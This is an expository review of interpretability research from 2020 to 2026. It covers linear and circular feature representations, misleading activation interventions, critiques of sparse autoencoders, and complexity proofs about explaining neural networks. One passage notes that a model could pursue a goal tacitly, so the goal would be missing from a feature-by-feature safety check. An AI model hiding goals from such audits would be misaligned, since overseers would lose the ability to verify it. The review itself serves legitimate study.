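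Superposition might be easier to avoid in other matrix-based designs. Mixture-of-experts models divide their units into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token, so they can have more units for the same amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues suggested that such models should need less superposition, since a unit for German text would require no computation while the model processes French.

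## 2024 to 2026: testing whether features are directions

Sparse autoencoders and the usual account of superposition both assume that a model stores its features as directions. If some features take another form, a dictionary of directions, however large, will miss them or break them into pieces. From 2024 onwards, researchers looked for such features and checked whether the directions they had already found did what their labels suggested.

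### Some features or all of them

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers leave open how many features the hypothesis covers. In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some of them are.

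A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some" features it covers. The weak version also has plenty of support, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But Lee and colleagues point out that evidence about one feature does not carry over to another, even one with the same name. For example, one study of gender tested pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", while another looked at how a model continues a sentence about a nurse.

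Smith doubted the strong version. His main reason came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can act on knowledge it does not represent anywhere. Suppose a chess program chooses one move over another because it has searched thousands of continuations and that move led to better positions on average. The program stores its choice, but the reason for it exists only in the search as a whole. Smith called such knowledge tacit. He added that some knowledge has to be tacit, because a program that looked up a rule before every step would also need a rule for applying that rule, and so on without end.

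This argument shows what is possible, not what language models do, and Smith himself would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Tacit knowledge can also be readable. "It searches ahead and picks the move with the best average outcome" explains the chess program briefly and accurately, although it describes a procedure rather than a feature. The argument is a stronger objection to the plan of making a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one, because a model might pursue a goal tacitly, as a bacterium pursues reproduction, and that goal would be missing from the list.

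### Circles for days and months

A feature can also be explicit without being a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. Many apparent examples can be split into simpler features. A place's location splits into latitude and longitude, which can vary independently, and "breed of dog" can be split into one feature per breed, with only one active at a time. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if neither kind of split is possible, however the axes are rotated.

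The days of the week are their best-known example. We can number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and put day k at the point

(cos(360° · k/7), sin(360° · k/7)).

Monday is then (1, 0), Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so it isn't enough to tell them apart. Sorting by the second coordinate puts the days in the wrong order, with Monday between Thursday and Friday. With both coordinates, the days lie on a circle, and moving forward one day is always a rotation of about 51 degrees.

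Engels and colleagues found such circles with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder tends to spread a circle over many dictionary entries that point in similar directions, so they grouped similar entries and looked at the shape each group produced. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century formed circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the team's test for irreducible features. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

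The researchers tested whether models use the circles by asking them 49 questions such as what day is two days from Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having them is not enough to answer the questions. In the two better models, the researchers moved the point on the circle from one day to another and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation.

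These circles refute the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but they can still be read. Each lies in a flat plane, so two weighted sums are enough to locate a point on it, and the point's angle gives the day. Engels and colleagues call the circles linear in this sense. The circle is arguably easier to interpret than seven unrelated directions, because it also shows the order of the days. The circles are a bigger problem for people who interpret an autoencoder's features one at a time, since each feature covers only part of the circle.

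### Spirals, and a circle that the sum does not use

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers as a generalised helix, a spiral that combines circles with a straight line. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining the helix representations of both into the one for the answer.

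A circle that repeats every ten numbers shows how this could work. Each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same as 144 degrees, the position of 4. This is the last digit of 14. Circles with other periods can supply what is missing. Because the model stores points and not angles, it has to use a formula such as

cos(p + q) = cos p · cos q − sin p · sin q,

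which multiplies one input by another. No fixed weighted sum can do this, so the calculation needs the network's nonlinear parts, even though weighted sums can read both the inputs and the result.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B works out what month comes six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does not go halfway round its circle of months, as we might expect if models can add on circles.

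The evidence comes from swapping activations between questions. At layer 18, the researchers copied part of the activation for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. When they copied from a question about months into an addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. It gave different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. Even when the model could not work out which month comes twenty months after October, the activation copied from that question often produced the correct sum, 30.

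The researchers also could not reliably find the circle for the answer at the last word of the question until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the sum. They traced the sum to 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The circles they found at that layer repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which suits ordinary decimal addition but not months or weekdays. They had to enlarge these circles tenfold to steer the answers, which suggests that the circles do not fully control what happens later.

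This does not necessarily contradict the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circular representation at the word in the question that names the day or month. Later layers could read the month from that circle, turn it into a number and add it in the ordinary way. The interventions show that the model gets its input from the circle, but not that it calculates by moving around it.

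### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues also thought the circle of days might represent time continuously, so that points between two days would stand for the times in between. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly closer to Sunday than "Monday" did, and "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this and found seven separate points. They moved Llama-3.1-8B's activation for a weekday around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Earlier researchers had seen a smooth change, but they had edited activations close to the output, leaving few later layers to sharpen the differences.

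The time of day did shift the activation, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Gupta and colleagues also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the plane of the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model does represent the time of day, but in a different direction.

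The researchers considered whether points between days might mean the model was unsure of the day. When a prompt hedged between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, along the spoke of one day, instead of around the edge. In ordinary web text, the activations for one weekday looked scattered. But when the researchers replaced the weekday with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the points formed seven clusters, because the surrounding text had mostly shifted all the days together.

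This pattern arises partly because the model has to output a separate word for each of the seven days, but it remained when the researchers excluded those words. There are also only seven weekdays, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. For weekdays, the correct reading is simpler than the smooth curve suggested. Anyone who gives a meaning to every position on a curve through the seven points will invent features that the model does not have.

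### Symbols stored at different magnitudes

The circles and spirals are both consistent with the idea that a feature occupies its own small flat subspace. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger counterexample. The researchers trained recurrent networks to memorise and repeat up to nine random symbols. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single vector.

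The smallest networks stored all the symbols in the same directions but at different magnitudes. The decimal number 3.72 similarly stores three digits in a single number. A weighted sum of one number can only rescale it and add a constant, so it can't extract the 7. But we can recover the 7 by subtracting 3, multiplying the remaining 0.72 by ten, and reading the first digit of 7.2. Csordás and colleagues compare this code to an onion, because a reader has to peel off one layer to get to the next.

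They first looked for a separate subspace for each position in the sequence, then for each pair of neighbouring symbols. When both searches failed on the smallest networks, they inspected the gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the vector. The gates closed gradually, so later symbols entered at a smaller scale. The researchers then replaced one stored symbol with another, scaling the change to match the symbol's position, and checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence. The table shows how often each kind of edit worked.

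| Numbers in the vector | Subspace for each symbol | Subspace for each pair | Magnitude for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

This refutes the strong hypothesis for networks in general. The researchers could still describe the code in a sentence and use that description to edit the network's memory, so the result does not show that the code is unreadable. The description is incomplete, since the edits failed 17% of the time in the smallest network, although the network itself made mistakes on 5% of sequences.

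The networks with more dimensions had linear codes, which suggests that a shortage of dimensions pushes a network towards other kinds of code. Large transformers are also short of dimensions, but their residual streams are much wider than these vectors, and they do not have to fit a whole text into one vector. The experiment is therefore a reason to look for magnitude codes in transformers, but weak evidence that they are common there. In the bottom rows, two descriptions of the same network also work almost equally well, so a successful edit in these networks does not prove that the description behind it is the only correct one.

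### The right concept in Othello

A feature can look nonlinear because researchers are testing for the wrong concept. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes on its activations were right only 62–75% of the time when trained to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece. Probes trained to tell whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers.

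The two concepts are easy to convert into each other, but not with a weighted sum. Let c be 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. Then

m = c · p

is 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. If the network stores m and p as directions, recovering the colour means multiplying them, because c = m · p. This is the exclusive-or problem again, so no hyperplane in the plane of m and p can separate the black pieces from the white ones. Real activations contain other information, which presumably explains why the colour probes still did better than guessing.

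Someone who had tested only for black and white would have seemed to have a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. But the representation was almost perfectly linear when described with the network's own concept, which is a natural one for a player choosing a move. This also makes the strong hypothesis harder to refute, because whenever a concept turns out not to be linear, a defender can suggest that the network uses another one that nobody has thought of yet.

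Lee and colleagues propose avoiding such arguments by making narrower claims. Each claim should name the model, the place examined within it, the feature, and the data used for the test. The feature is linearly represented there if some weighted sum predicts it with an average error below a stated limit. In the Othello case, the claim would be that the fourth layer of this model linearly represents "mine or yours" on positions from a given collection of games, and other data could refute it.

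In the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear formula could predict the representation of a capital from that of its country, but this approach failed for companies and their chief executives. The difference seems to depend on how often the two names occur together in the training data. The layer also matters. The main proofs that language models should have linear features apply only to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

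The proposal makes claims testable, but a large model could contain millions of features, and success with one would no longer be evidence about the others. We would still need a more general account to know where to look.

### Information that the model does not use

Lee and colleagues also want researchers to state in each claim whether the model uses the feature that a probe can read. For example, a probe can read Llama's circular representation of the answer in later layers, but only after the model has computed the sum.

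The usual test for use is an intervention. To test a direction v, researchers run the model on two prompts, A and B. They measure how far each activation extends along v, and change the activation for B to match the one for A:

new B = B + (v·A − v·B) · v,

where v has a length of 1. If the model now answers B as it would answer A, the direction seems to carry the relevant information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose a layer has two units, and the rest of the model ignores the first one. The first unit is 1 when a prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and −1 when it is about the Colosseum. The second unit could change the model's answer to "Paris" if it were active, but it is 0 for both prompts. The two activations are therefore

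Eiffel Tower: (1, 0)
Colosseum: (−1, 0).

The Eiffel Tower's activation has a component of 0.71 along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71), and the Colosseum's has a component of −0.71, a difference of about 1.41. Adding 1.41 times v to the Colosseum's activation moves it by (1, 1), to (0, 1). The second unit is now active, and the model outputs Paris as the Colosseum's location.

The intervention changed the answer, but the model does not use this direction to tell the two monuments apart. The first unit differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the answer. The second can affect the answer, but it is 0 in both prompts. By mixing the two units, the intervention activated a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. Copying either unit alone from one prompt to the other would expose the mistake, because the answer would stay the same.

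Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in a real language model. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to". They searched for a direction that would change the answer and found one in an MLP layer that, according to an earlier analysis, hardly contributes to the task. They also found the problem in fact editing, where a small change to a layer's weights can make a model state a new fact even if that layer never stored the old one.

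They think such interventions can still be useful. Using the same sentences, they found another direction that encodes the positions of the names, and confirmed its role by tracing how the model uses it. They recommend this kind of additional evidence, and consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than the hidden units of an MLP. Feucht and colleagues meet this standard fairly well. They found their subspaces with a similar search, but in the residual stream, and directions learned only from addition problems also changed answers about months. They then identified units that write to those directions.

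### Sparse autoencoders under test

Researchers had often judged sparse autoencoders by how easily people or language models could describe their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether this measure depends on anything the model has learned. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

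In the automatic ratings, a language model used a feature's written description to judge whether the right words in a text were marked. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why random models do so well. A random transformer has learned nothing about cats, but it still gives the word "cat" the same starting vector every time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active for this word and easy to label. The label correctly describes the text, but not anything the model has learned to compute.

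Heap and colleagues also measured whether each feature responded mostly to one word or to many, and found a difference that the readability scores missed. In trained models, but not in random ones, features became less tied to single words in later layers, as we would expect if the trained models were building more abstract concepts. Readability scores separated trained from random models more clearly when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. Autoencoders trained on chess models also recovered much more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones. So autoencoders can find learned features, but a high average readability score is not evidence that they have.

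Barez and colleagues also list the problem that the features change with the random numbers used to start the autoencoder's training. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared autoencoders that differed only in those numbers. In one comparison, of autoencoders with about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared.

Two dictionaries can differ and both be accurate. Suppose a model represents shapes that are red, blue or green, and round, square or triangular, using six perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each colour and shape. A dictionary with six entries can describe a red circle as "red" plus "circle", with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, can describe it as "red circle", with a strength of about 1.41. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the usual penalty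 on total strength is lower for the second, even though the first corresponds better to how the model is organised. An autoencoder with room for both kinds of entry might learn some of each, and the mixture could depend on how its training started.

This kind of non-uniqueness is harmless, because "red circle" converts exactly into "red" and "circle". But it gives reason to doubt that a large enough autoencoder will recover the model's own list of features, and it makes counting dictionary entries a poor way to count features.

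Other comparisons in 2025 tested whether autoencoders help with practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or classifying texts when there are few examples. Simple probes trained directly on the model's activations generally did as well or better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had worked extensively on autoencoders, gave them a lower priority after such results.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these tasks favour probes. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept somebody has already chosen, while an autoencoder can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. Smith, who had worked on autoencoders himself, came to regard them as useful for exploring a model and finding faults, but not for discovering its true variables. That seems fair. It is a retreat from the strong hypothesis, but features don't have to be unique or complete to be useful.

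### How much of a model people can now read

To explain a model's answer, we also need to know how its features affect one another. In 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace these effects for a single prompt. The researchers replaced a model's MLPs with a substitute built from sparse features, then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

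This is a real intermediate step in a commercial model, supported by an intervention. But Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even in those cases, a graph covers only part of the computation. It includes error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, and it takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. Each graph also applies to only one prompt.

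OpenAI tried changing the model instead. In November 2025, its researchers described transformers trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a quotation in computer code, the researchers could isolate a small set of units and connections that performed the task and trace the computation step by step. These sets were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the models were far smaller than commercial ones and inefficient to train, and most of what they computed remained unexplained.

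In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write the weights of small transformers in code, without any training, and asked it to keep them understandable. On 13 tasks with exact answers, such as sorting and multiplication, the agent's best models got every test example right. The smallest models that did so had a median of 166 parameters.

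One of these models finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair (A, B) with their difference and the smaller of the two. For 12 and 8, the pairs are

(12, 8) → (4, 8) → (4, 4) → (0, 4) → (4, 0),

and the answer is 4. Each step needs only weighted sums and three ReLU units. For example, relu(A − B) + relu(B − A) gives the difference, and A − relu(A − B) gives the smaller number. The model repeats this step 1,000 times.

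To test readability, the researchers had an AI model describe each transformer in at most 200 words, then asked a new session to rebuild it from the description alone. All the rebuilt models for the exact tasks were perfect on new examples. So a transformer built from weighted sums and ReLUs can be completely readable if someone chooses its weights to make it so.

Ordinary language was harder for the agent's models, which did reasonably well on three of four tasks but failed to recognise paraphrases. The models have about 190,000 parameters and rely on crude rules. The best one for judging whether a review is positive looks for 1,515 handwritten word patterns and counts a positive word as negative when it follows a negation. Its weights are easy to explain, but it captures only a small part of what a trained language model encodes about English.

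## 2020 to 2026: what has been proved about the limits of explanation

Nobody has yet written a readable transformer that handles ordinary English, perhaps because none exists. A proof might settle whether one does. Since 2020, researchers have published proofs and exhaustive counts that bear on three of the four barriers: how long it takes to find an explanation, whether a network has only one explanation, and how short an explanation can be.

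### Four questions about a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, set out to test the common claim that linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks. In their setting, every input is 0 or 1, and the model either accepts or rejects. They compare kinds of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a decision, which they call explainability queries:

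- *Minimum change.* Would changing at most k inputs reverse the decision?
- *Smallest sufficient reason.* A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values settle the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. Is there one with at most k inputs?
- *Checking a reason.* Is a given set of inputs a sufficient reason?
- *Counting.* If we fix some inputs, how many settings of the others does the model accept?

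Suppose a perceptron, a single unit with no hidden layers, has binary inputs and accepts when 3x1 + 5x2 + 7x3 is at least 8. It accepts the input (1, 1, 1), which gives a total of 15. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we fix the inputs with the largest weights first. If we fix only x3 at 1, the other two could both be 0, which gives a total of 7 and a rejection. If we also fix x2 at 1, the total is at least 12, so the smallest sufficient reason has two inputs. This method always works for this input because no other set of the same size guarantees a higher total. A similar ranking works with negative weights or inputs that are 0.

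The same ranking also gives the fewest changes that would reverse the decision. Switching off x3 alone leaves a total of 8, which is just enough to keep the decision, so reversing it takes two changes.

The unit accepts whenever at least two of its three inputs are on. This covers four of the eight possible combinations, three with exactly two inputs on and one with all three on. The inputs are therefore interchangeable, and x3 matters no more than the other two, even though its weight is 7 and theirs are 3 and 5.

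The table shows how hard each query is for three kinds of model. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on single inputs, where no path tests the same input twice. Decision trees are a special case.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
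| Checking a reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Counting | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The entries are complexity classes, and "complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class.

- *PTIME* problems have a method whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.
- *NP* problems have evidence for every "yes" that a computer can check quickly, such as a list of inputs to change. Nobody knows a quick way to find such evidence for an NP-complete problem, and most experts doubt that one exists.
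- *coNP* problems have quickly checkable evidence for every "no". One counterexample, for instance, is enough to show that a set of inputs is not a sufficient reason.
- *Σ₂ᵖ* problems ask whether something exists that withstands every possible counterexample. Experts believe that the hardest of them are harder than anything in NP.
- *#P* problems ask how many solutions there are, and the hardest of these are probably harder still.

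Multilayer perceptrons do badly in this table because their units can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, relu(1 − x) is NOT, and relu(x1 + x2 − 1) is AND. A network can therefore encode any logical formula, and answering a question about the network can require answering one about the formula. For example, a network's decision to accept is guaranteed with no inputs fixed only if the formula is true for every possible input, and checking that is coNP-complete.

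A computer program can also contain any logical formula, so the questions in the right-hand column are just as hard for programs that people write by hand. Weighted sums therefore aren't the cause of the difficulty. The questions also refer only to a model's inputs and outputs, so two networks with the same behaviour have the same answers, even if one has a clear label on every hidden unit and the other has hidden units that nobody can interpret. These proofs are about explaining decisions rather than reading representations.

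Which models rank as more interpretable also depends on the question. Decision trees are a standard example of a readable model, yet finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for them and easy for a perceptron. Counting, however, is easier for decision trees than for perceptrons. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

They also compared shallow and deep networks. The complexity classes in the table don't separate the two, because every problem in the right-hand column is already hard for networks with a few layers. A finer analysis treats k as small and limits the number of digits in each weight. It shows, for example, that the minimum-change problem is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, though this relies on an unproved assumption about the classes involved.

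### Where one weighted sum is already hard

The entry for counting in the perceptron column does concern weighted sums. Suppose three items weigh 3, 5 and 7 kilograms and a bag can hold 7 kilograms. The selections that fit are exactly the inputs that the example unit rejects. Counting such selections for an arbitrary list of items is known to be #P-complete, so counting is intractable even for a single weighted sum.

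The count is easy, however, if the weights are small whole numbers, because a computer can build a table of how many selections reach each total. Even for weights with many digits, Barceló and colleagues show that a quick method can get within any chosen percentage of the right count. That is accurate enough for someone who only wants to know whether a unit accepts about half of its inputs. For multilayer perceptrons, no such quick method exists under standard assumptions.

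A more worrying result concerns explanations of a whole model rather than a single decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) define a global sufficient reason as a set of inputs that determines the output in every case, so the remaining inputs never matter. They prove that checking whether a set meets this definition is coNP-complete even for one perceptron.

To see why, add a fourth input with a weight of 1 to the example. It affects the decision only if the other three add up to exactly 7, one short of the threshold. This happens when x3 is on alone, so the fourth input matters. If the threshold is raised to 10, the other three would have to add up to 9. Their possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 15, so the fourth input never matters, although its weight is not zero. With a hundred other inputs, there would be about 10³⁰ possible combinations.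 The proof is based on the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

Finding the smallest global sufficient reason is coNP-complete for both a single weighted sum and a deep network, so hidden layers don't change the complexity class. Bassan and colleagues also found that explaining a whole model can be easier than explaining one decision. Going from one decision to the whole model, finding the smallest sufficient reason drops from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete for networks, and from NP-complete to PTIME for decision trees. This is because a model has only one minimal global reason, the set of all inputs that ever matter, while a single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons. The three-input unit has three minimal reasons for accepting (1, 1, 1), one for each pair of inputs, but its only minimal global reason is all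 three inputs.

A sufficient reason has to hold for many inputs that are unrealistic. For example, some pixels of a handwritten 0 may be enough for a program to tell it from a 1, but might not be if the other pixels showed part of a cat. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) therefore studies explanations that only have to hold for realistic inputs, and uses a second model to decide which inputs are realistic.

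This makes the explanations more sensible but harder to find. If the second model is a multilayer perceptron, finding a perceptron's smallest sufficient reason goes from PTIME to Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because explaining the decision now involves explaining the second model too. Minimum change is easy with one hyperplane, but it becomes NP-complete even when the second model is a perceptron, which adds only one more. Suppose one unit accepts totals of at least 8, and the other marks totals of at most 8 as realistic. Finding a realistic input that the first unit accepts then means finding weights that add up to exactly 8, which is the subset-sum problem again.

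Researchers who study a network's inner workings often look for a circuit, a set of units and connections that performs a task without the rest of the network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 proof by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham that finding the smallest such circuit is intractable.

### Hard in the worst case

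All these proofs concern the worst case. They construct networks that encode difficult puzzles to show that, under standard assumptions, no method is quick for every possible network. Barceló and colleagues and Amir and colleagues both list this focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work. There is no obvious reason why a network trained to recognise birds would encode such puzzles. Trained networks might therefore be easier to explain, but it would take further evidence to show that they are.

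Requiring less of an explanation can also make it easier to compute. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) require a global reason to preserve the model's decisions only with a chosen average probability, such as 95%, over a fixed set of examples. Their method starts with all inputs and repeatedly removes the one whose loss lowers this probability least, stopping when any further removal would take it below the chosen level. They prove that the result contains no superfluous inputs, and that the method takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks.

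The method works because knowing one more input never lowers the average, although it can lower the value for a single decision. For example, if all eight inputs are equally likely, the three-input unit accepts with probability 1/2. It accepts (1, 1, 0), but fixing only x3 = 0 lowers the probability of acceptance to 1/4. The researchers prove that explaining single decisions remains NP-hard for neural networks, even over a fixed set of examples.

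Their tractable version has a weakness, because it compares a decision only with decisions on other examples that share the selected values. If a hospital's data include a different number for each patient, the patient number alone is a perfect global reason for every decision. This explanation is quick to find and correct by definition, but worthless to a doctor. Someone still has to choose inputs and examples that make the explanation meaningful.

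### Thousands of accounts of one tiny network

Finding one explanation quickly would not guarantee that it is the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

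For every possible circuit in this network, they deleted everything outside the circuit and checked whether it still gave the right answers. Eighty-five circuits made no errors. For each of these, they tried to interpret every unit as a logic gate by splitting its activations into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. The interpretations of neighbouring units had to be consistent. On average, 535.8 interpretations per circuit passed, for a total of 45,543.

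They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two logical procedures for exclusive-or and looking for units that might carry them out. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the procedure, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure.

A small invented network shows how such numbers can arise. It is the exclusive-or network from earlier, with its first hidden unit divided into two copies:

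h1 = relu(x1 + x2)
h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)
h3 = relu(x1 + x2)
y = 0.5 · h1 + 0.5 · h3 − 2 · h2

The activation of h1 is 0 if neither input is on, 1 if one is on and 2 if both are. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", h1 is an OR gate. If we count only 2, it is an AND gate. The AND interpretation fails in the original network because both hidden units would be "off" for (0, 0) and (1, 0), although the answers to these inputs differ. The new network has three valid interpretations instead of one, since h1, h3 or both can be OR gates, with any remaining one of the two an AND gate. The new network also has more circuits. If we delete h3, the outputs for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which is still correct if anything above 0.25 counts as 1.

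But the three interpretations of the new network don't really conflict. The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on, and "OR" and "AND" each describe part of that count. We have to choose between them only because each unit has to be interpreted as a gate with two values. Méloux and colleagues also call two explanations incompatible if they place the same procedure in different parts of the network. By that standard, a machine with a main pump and a backup pump has two incompatible explanations. Some of the 45,543 interpretations may therefore be incompatible only in this sense.

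The study is still a serious warning, because many published circuit explanations rest on the same kinds of test. If thousands of explanations of a tiny network can pass, passing is weak evidence that an explanation is the right one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one either.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last few layers, which had three units each. These layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

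This ambiguity differs from the one Locatello and colleagues proved for unlabelled pictures, because here the researchers could see every weight. It can also arise in systems that don't use weighted sums. Any device with spare parts can keep working after losing one of several parts, and a hand-built logic circuit with a duplicate gate would fail the same uniqueness test.

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues point to an earlier dispute about the misleading interventions that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations could still be used to predict and change the model's behavior. Physicists also accept more than one formulation of classical mechanics, because the formulations make the same predictions.

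This reply works as long as the explanations agree about everything that matters to their users. Two explanations of a circuit may agree on all the tested inputs and differ on others. Someone who wants to predict whether a model will behave safely in a new situation needs to know which explanation to trust there.

### When two interpretations count as the same

Méloux and colleagues counted interpretations as distinct even when they differed only in unimportant ways. Sun and Toneva propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, an interpretation is defined by the set of models that implement it, so finding several circuits for it is no longer a problem in itself.

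They turned this into a test for whether two models share an interpretation, even if nobody knows what it is:

1. Make variants of each model by altering only parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can convert one model's activations into another's.
3. Check whether a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.

If the two models share an interpretation, the last step should do no better than a coin toss, and the score, called congruity, is close to 1. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants.

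The researchers first tried this on a task where they knew the right answer. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They built a transformer for each procedure and made 100 variants of each transformer. Pairs of models with the same procedure had high scores. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged only 0.01. The measure therefore detects degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

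They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models on sentences about giving, like those Makelov and colleagues used. Earlier work had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters counted as equivalent, so interpreting the smaller one might be enough for this task. The researchers could not fully explain why a few pairs from different families also had raised scores.

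Sun and Toneva prove bounds in both directions between differences in two models' activations and differences in their interpretations. If the activations differ by more than the models' outputs and approximation errors can account for, the interpretations must differ too. Similar activations imply similar interpretations only if the interpretations are specific enough. For example, "it computes exclusive-or" fits every network that does so, however it works, so comparing activations reveals little about an interpretation this vague.

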